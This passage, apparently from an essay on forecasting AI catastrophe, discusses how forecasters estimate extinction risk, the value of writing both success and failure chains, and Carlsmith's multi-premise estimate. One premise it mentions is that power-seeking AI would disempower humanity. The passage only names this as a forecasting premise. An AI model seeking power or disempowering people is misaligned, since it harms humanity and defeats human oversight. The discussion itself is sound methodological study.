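A sceptic in the collaboration argued that the concerned group found it much easier to imagine disasters than harmless futures. The superforecaster who hadn't thought of aliens may have made the opposite mistake and given too low a probability of extinction. People usually miss other routes to disaster when they write a default-success chain, and other routes to safety when they write a default-failure chain. They could try writing the other chain too. If Alice puts catastrophe at 5% with one chain and survival at 26% with the other, her estimates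 add up to only 31%, which leaves 69 percentage points unexplained.

The processes also overlap more than the argument suggests, because people can use different methods for different steps of the same estimate. Carlsmith's first premise is mostly a forecast of technological progress, and people have a record of making such forecasts. They have usually underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise the probability of this premise. Raising it from 65% to 95% and leaving the others alone would increase his total from 5.1% to about 7.5%. Nobody has a comparable record on his fifth premise, that AI that seeks power would go on to disempower humanity, so a good forecaster of AI progress deserves extra trust on the first premise but not necessarily on the fifth.

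We lack evidence about how well people judge long arguments in general. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments about AI also trust such arguments in other debates, and whether these people forecast more or less accurately. Researchers could test this by giving people arguments with several steps about events only a few years away, and asking them for the probability of each step and of the conclusion.
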